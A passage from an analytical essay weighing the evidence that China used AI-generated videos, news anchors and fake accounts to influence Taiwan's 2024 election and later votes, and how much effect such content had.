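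The security official in the Taipei Times story named a different agency, the Ministry of State Security, which is China's civilian intelligence agency and is separate from the ordinary police. Daily Maverick's *China may be behind fake videos of Taiwan’s leader, report says* (2024), which carries a Bloomberg report on the story, quotes the official's view that the content and its spread "bore the characteristic traits" of an operation by that ministry. The two attributions could both be right if the agencies worked together or used the same contractors, but neither confirms the other on who was in charge.

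The official's statement deserves some weight, because a security agency may have intercepts or informants that it can't reveal. Still, the official was anonymous, gave only a judgement of style and language, and served a government whose president the videos targeted. The story appeared on 11 January, two days before the vote, when blaming Beijing could also help the governing party.

According to *Targeting Taiwan* (2024), a report by the Atlantic Council's digital research unit, DFRLab, several Taiwanese security officials said that senior Chinese leaders had met in December 2023 to coordinate their influence on the election, partly to hide evidence of Beijing's involvement. ASPI lists the Propaganda Department, the Ministry of State Security, the defence ministry and the Taiwan Affairs Office as participants. Such a meeting would help explain how several agencies could have contributed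 to one campaign. But the claim rests on Taiwanese intelligence, including a memo that ASPI urged Taiwan to share with other democracies. Neither DFRLab nor ASPI says that the participants discussed the e-book.

The main evidence against Chinese involvement is that the lab did not find China's state media amplifying the e-book. Puma Shen said before the election, in remarks preserved by the AI Incident Database, that official Chinese media often amplified rumours within hours.

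The lab found that the largest manipulation campaigns of 2024 relied more on unofficial accounts than those around Taiwan's 2022 local elections did. GMF thinks this is because Chinese officials wanted to be able to deny any connection with obvious falsehoods. A state newspaper would have had good reason to avoid a book about a president's sex life. But an analyst who treats state media coverage as a sign of Beijing's involvement cannot also treat silence as a sign of it. The silence is therefore compatible with a covert state operation but is not evidence of one.

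Other videos from the same election had a more visible connection to the Chinese state. In the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *AI-Generated Disinformation in the 2024 Taiwan Presidential Election* (2025), Wang describes more than 20 new YouTube channels whose AI presenters read out Chinese state media articles attacking DPP politicians. This doesn't prove who ran the channels, since anyone can copy an article, but the source of the text is known, whereas the e-book is attributed only to a pseudonym.

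Beijing denied interfering in the election. On 29 November, Chen Binhua, a spokesman for China's Taiwan Affairs Office, dismissed the DPP's allegations as baseless rumours (TVBS News, *TAO spokesperson denies Beijing election meddling claims*, 2023). In December, a defence ministry spokesman, Wu Qian, accused the party of "hyping up" the issue to manipulate the election (New Straits Times, *China says Taiwan hyping election interference claims*, 2023). Chen repeated the denial on 4 January, according to the state newspaper China Daily (Zhang, *Smears a common trick of Taiwan DPP, says Chinese mainland spokesman*, 2024).

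All three statements came before the main coverage of the e-book, and none mentioned it. After Microsoft published its findings in April, the Global Times, another state newspaper, quoted a commentator who said American companies were trying to discredit their Chinese competitors in AI.

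## What the episode showed about AI in influence operations

On 11 January 2024, two days before the vote, the Taipei Times ran its story about the e-book videos under the headline "China is posting fake videos of president: sources". The headline and opening sentence, both reproduced by Newsweek Japan, presented Beijing's role as a fact. Bloomberg covered the story the same day, hedging its headline with "may be" and "report says". Its article, as published in Daily Maverick, mentions a single source, a national security official whom the Taipei Times did not name. Bloomberg's journalists had seen some of the videos and could confirm that they made false claims about Tsai's private life, but they relied on the newspaper's official for who had made them.

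Microsoft's April 2024 report also cited the Taipei Times story. The accounts of those videos in the Taipei Times, Bloomberg and Microsoft's report all trace back to one anonymous official, but a reader could easily mistake them for three independent sources.

More thorough work also appeared under headlines that overstated the evidence. ASPI named Beijing in the title of its article, but in the text it judged only that the network promoting the e-book was "likely" linked to Spamouflage. By September 2026, Tech Policy Press' *China's disinformation operations in Taiwan are changing with AI* had dropped the "likely", summarising ASPI as having found that Spamouflage used AI news anchors to spread the book.

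Taiwan News opened its report on the lab's 19 January press conference with the claim that China had improved its disinformation tools and increased its efforts. It mentioned only later that the analysts had difficulty telling manipulation from genuine opinion.

In April, Microsoft said this was the first time its threat researchers had seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. Microsoft could have missed an earlier case, and it did not think these attempts had worked.

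### Estimates of the effect

Under the heading "AI surges (but fails to sway)", Microsoft judged that AI content still had little impact on audiences, though it might prove effective later. The report contains no polling to support this. The only concrete fact it gives about the Taiwanese audience is that the forged recordings of Terry Gou reached few people. Those recordings can't have swayed an election, but a fake that reached a large audience might have had more effect.

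Wendiggensen (2025) was more sceptical still in *The Real AI Race*, a talk at a security conference. He ran many videos, articles and social media posts through open-source AI tools and found no significant AI disinformation campaign from China. He concluded that AI content had minimal impact because few people engaged with it. This is compatible with ASPI's count of hundreds of videos about the e-book if "significant" refers to the audience, since a network can post hundreds of videos that almost nobody reacts to.

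Wendiggensen thinks the real influence came from Taiwanese billionaires with financial ties to China, who bought into local media outlets or founded new ones. These outlets favoured the parties friendlier to Beijing and reached millions of viewers. He points out that those parties lost the presidency but won control of the legislature. The outlets may be a better place to look for influence than YouTube, but their large audiences don't prove that they persuaded voters either. After eight years of DPP government, many voters had their own reasons to want a change.

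In the week from 30 December to 6 January, Taiwan AI Labs attributed 41,733 of 2,232,393 items of social media activity, or 1.87%, to 3,495 troll accounts it considered fake. The *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* does not treat all of these accounts as pro-Beijing. The troll group that shared the most links on Facebook mainly criticised the Chinese Communist Party, and other fake accounts promoted Taiwan's government and ruling party after an alert from the defence ministry. The 1.87% figure is also not an estimate of AI content, because a person can run a troll account by hand.

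The trolls were also spread unevenly. They wrote 20.92% of the comments on President Tsai's Facebook page, far above the average, compared with 7.04% on Lai's and 1.76% on Hou's. All of these numbers depend on Taiwan AI Labs having identified the troll accounts correctly.

Austin Wang came closest to measuring a change in opinion. He studied the altered version of Lai's campaign film, in which Lai seemed to admit to having an illegitimate child. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's summary reports that public interest in the rumour spiked after accounts mass-posted the video on 9 January, and that supporters of Lai's opponents then rated him lower. Wang found no significant effect on overall public opinion, and he considers AI content a minor part of the disinformation before the election.

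The lower ratings may have had other causes. A fake DNA test about the same supposed child had been circulating since 7 January, and partisan feelings tend to harden in the last days of a campaign. The people who lowered their ratings already supported other candidates, so Lai probably lost few votes as a result. A before-and-after comparison cannot establish the foundation's claim that AI content "managed to polarize voters".

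### The lab's voter poll

Niven (2024) argues in *How Taiwan Should Combat China's Information War* that the result of a single election is the wrong measure of Beijing's influence operations, because defeating the DPP is only one of Beijing's aims. He writes that Beijing also wants to make China's system of government attractive, convince Taiwanese that resistance is futile and that their allies will not come, and wear down trust in democracy. Manipulators pursue these aims by building "deep narratives", Niven's term for broad beliefs that form gradually from many small stories. For instance, repeated stories about corrupt officials may eventually persuade people that their government is corrupt by nature, even if no single story changes a vote.

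The lab polled a representative sample of voters ahead of the election and asked whether they believed narratives it had seen Beijing promote. Niven does not give the sample size or the margin of error. The timing is also unclear, because he dates the poll to before the election but says the lab asked respondents whom they had voted for and whether they had changed their vote. The lab may have gone back to them afterwards, or the questions may have been about voting intentions.

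Beijing had failed at the first of these further aims. Fewer than 10% of Taiwanese consider China trustworthy, and most prefer to keep the island's current status. Beijing's narratives about Taiwan's weakness did better. A clear majority of KMT voters and a slimmer majority of TPP voters accepted a set of claims, one of which was that the United States would "definitely not" send military help if China attacked.

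Among KMT voters, 57% said they distrusted the electoral system, while 66% of TPP voters said they trusted electoral processes. Niven expected the TPP figure to go out of date quickly because rumours of electoral fraud spread among the party's voters after its defeat. Clear majorities of both parties' supporters agreed that the government was no different from the Chinese Communist Party and that Taiwan lacked freedom of speech.

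Niven's strongest evidence concerns a conspiracy theory that DPP corruption had led to dangerous Taiwanese-made vaccines. Respondents who had switched from the DPP to the KMT or the TPP cited it as their reason more often than any other issue. Belief in the theory also had a correlation of −0.62 with satisfaction with Taiwan's democracy, the strongest negative correlation of any of the narratives. This is a strong association for opinion data, since 0 would mean no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.

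The correlation doesn't show that manipulation caused the dissatisfaction. Someone who already dislikes the DPP is more likely to believe the worst about its vaccines, and also more likely to be unhappy with a democracy that keeps electing it. Party loyalty could therefore explain much of the correlation without any influence from Beijing. The switchers' explanations are somewhat better evidence, because these people had once voted for the DPP. But voters don't always know why they changed their minds, and some may have decided to leave the party first and adopted the vaccine story later.

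Even if the theory reduced the DPP's vote, the poll can't show where respondents heard it, and Niven accepts that local allies start many of the stories Beijing spreads. He infers from the scale and duration of the Communist Party's campaigns that it "likely bears significant responsibility" for the shift in attitudes. That is plausible, but one poll can't establish that attitudes shifted, and testing his inference would require following the same people over time and recording what they had seen.

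The poll is even less informative about AI. It measured beliefs regardless of how they had spread, and the vaccine story dates back to the pandemic, before AI presenters became common in Taiwanese politics.

### How the lab's forecast held up

At the same press conference, the lab predicted that generative AI would make manipulation cheaper and more sophisticated and increase its volume. Volume has since risen. TaiwanPlus' *How Authoritarian Countries Target Democracies Like Taiwan Online* reports that Taiwan identified 45,000 fake accounts and over 2.3 million pieces of disinformation in 2025. The Global Taiwan Institute (2026), citing Taiwan's National Security Bureau, puts the increase since 2023 at 74%. In the first nine months of 2026, the Bureau collected more than 2.5 million "disputed messages", nearly 50% more than in the same period of 2025, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster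 SETN.

These totals include material that people made without AI. They also depend on how thoroughly the Bureau searches, which varies with its staff and software. The totals are consistent with the lab's forecast, but individual cases show more clearly what AI contributed.

FactLink, a Taiwanese fact-checking group, found one such case in the mass recall votes of 2025, when voters decided whether to remove legislators whom critics considered too close to China. In TaiwanPlus' *The Impact of AI-Generated Influence Operations on Taiwan's Democracy*, FactLink's investigators describe AI-generated "mini clips" that targeted the recall campaigners and spread mainly through Facebook's short-video feed. The clips were a few seconds long and strongly emotional, with no text or story. Unlike the e-book, they contained no allegations for fact-checkers to check. Mary Ma, FactLink's head of investigations,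 said that people who shared the clips often knew they were AI-generated and didn't care. If she is right, better deepfake detection would not have helped much.

Watermarks showed that most of the clips came from Chinese AI tools. FactLink's founder, Summer Chen, pointed out that this did not prove China had run the campaign. FactLink also could not confirm any effect on the vote results.

The largest figure for AI-generated content comes from the campaign for the local elections of 28 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Taiwan told Meta about some 260 accounts that had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos. An internal government report counted 2.35 million interactions with the videos, such as comments and shares, or about 1,100 per video. Most of the videos attacked DPP politicians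 and policies. Some claimed that Puma Shen, the lab's former chairman and by then the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, had been a bully at school, which he denied.

If the count is accurate, the videos drew a far larger response than anyone documented for AI videos in 2024. But the count may include comments mocking the videos and interactions between fake accounts. The officials who called the videos part of a Chinese campaign also served the government that most of the videos attacked.

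Since 2023, a candidate targeted by a deepfake has been able to ask the police to examine it and, if they confirm the forgery, require platforms to remove it within two days. In *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, Lin (2026) reported on 1 October that nobody had ever used the procedure, partly because it applies only after the official election notice and so does not cover earlier fakes.

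AI has also begun to weaken one of the main clues to a text's origin. In June 2026, Wen and Shih quoted an expert who said that the Boundless Group, a company in the Chinese province of Hebei, used AI to rewrite Chinese articles in the traditional characters and idiom of Taiwan. The company then spread them through lifestyle pages that turned to politics at election time. The lab's best evidence that the e-book had a mainland author was its character-conversion errors. A competent language model would make few such errors, so an analyst examining a similar book today might have much less evidence of its origin.

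The leaked files of GoLaxy, a Chinese data company, suggest how far AI could automate influence operations. Jasper Hewitt, one of the lab's analysts, told TaiwanPlus that the company was developing a fully automated system for such operations. It would detect current political narratives and then choose targets, such as influencers and politically active users. It would generate content about those targets, such as criticism, and deliver it through many fake accounts. Hewitt said that the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences had founded GoLaxy and that the company had projects with China's internet regulator and a body under the Central Military Commission.

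The files also contained weekly AI-generated reports on Taiwan's previous presidential election. GoLaxy was therefore using AI to monitor the campaign, much as Taiwan AI Labs did when it used a language model to summarise its weekly findings. Hewitt inferred from the detail of this material that Taiwan was the company's main target. The material he described is good evidence of intent, and full automation would cut labour costs, but he did not identify any post from the 2024 campaign that the system had written. Some of the material on other countries seemed meant to show what the company could do there, and a firm looking for customers would also keep such material in its files.

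Other campaigns from these years showed no clear sign of AI. NewsGuard reports that during the recall votes, the lab found 51 accounts that posed as Taiwanese women on dating sites and posted the same slogan against the DPP's camp 91 times. The identical wording suggests that whoever ran the accounts either had not adopted AI or did not bother to use it.

The nearly 2,700 accounts that Taiwan reported to Meta in November 2026 were similarly crude. They were on Threads, Meta's text-based network, which is popular in Taiwan, and almost all were less than four months old. In a sample of 2,400, officials found 27 clusters with similar Chinese names and different numbers, and 74% listed China as their location, which would undermine any attempt to pass as Taiwanese. A simple script is enough to create accounts in batches like this. One official told Reuters that such accounts often started with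 posts about fortune-telling and other everyday interests, then criticized the government and announced that they would not vote. Meta removed the accounts but said that none had posted about the election and that most had no followers. Meta could see everything the accounts had posted, so its description of this batch is probably more accurate, and the official may have been describing other accounts.

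The lab's own finding came on 4 December, six days after the vote. CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reports that the accounts mostly criticised the DPP and that posts from 100 of them had drawn more than 25 million views. That averages over 250,000 views per account, though one person can account for many views and viewers may not have agreed with the posts. CNA's summary does not mention AI. Those 100 accounts probably reached far more people than the nearly 2,700 that Meta had taken down, so the number of fake accounts is a poor measure of how many voters an operation reaches.
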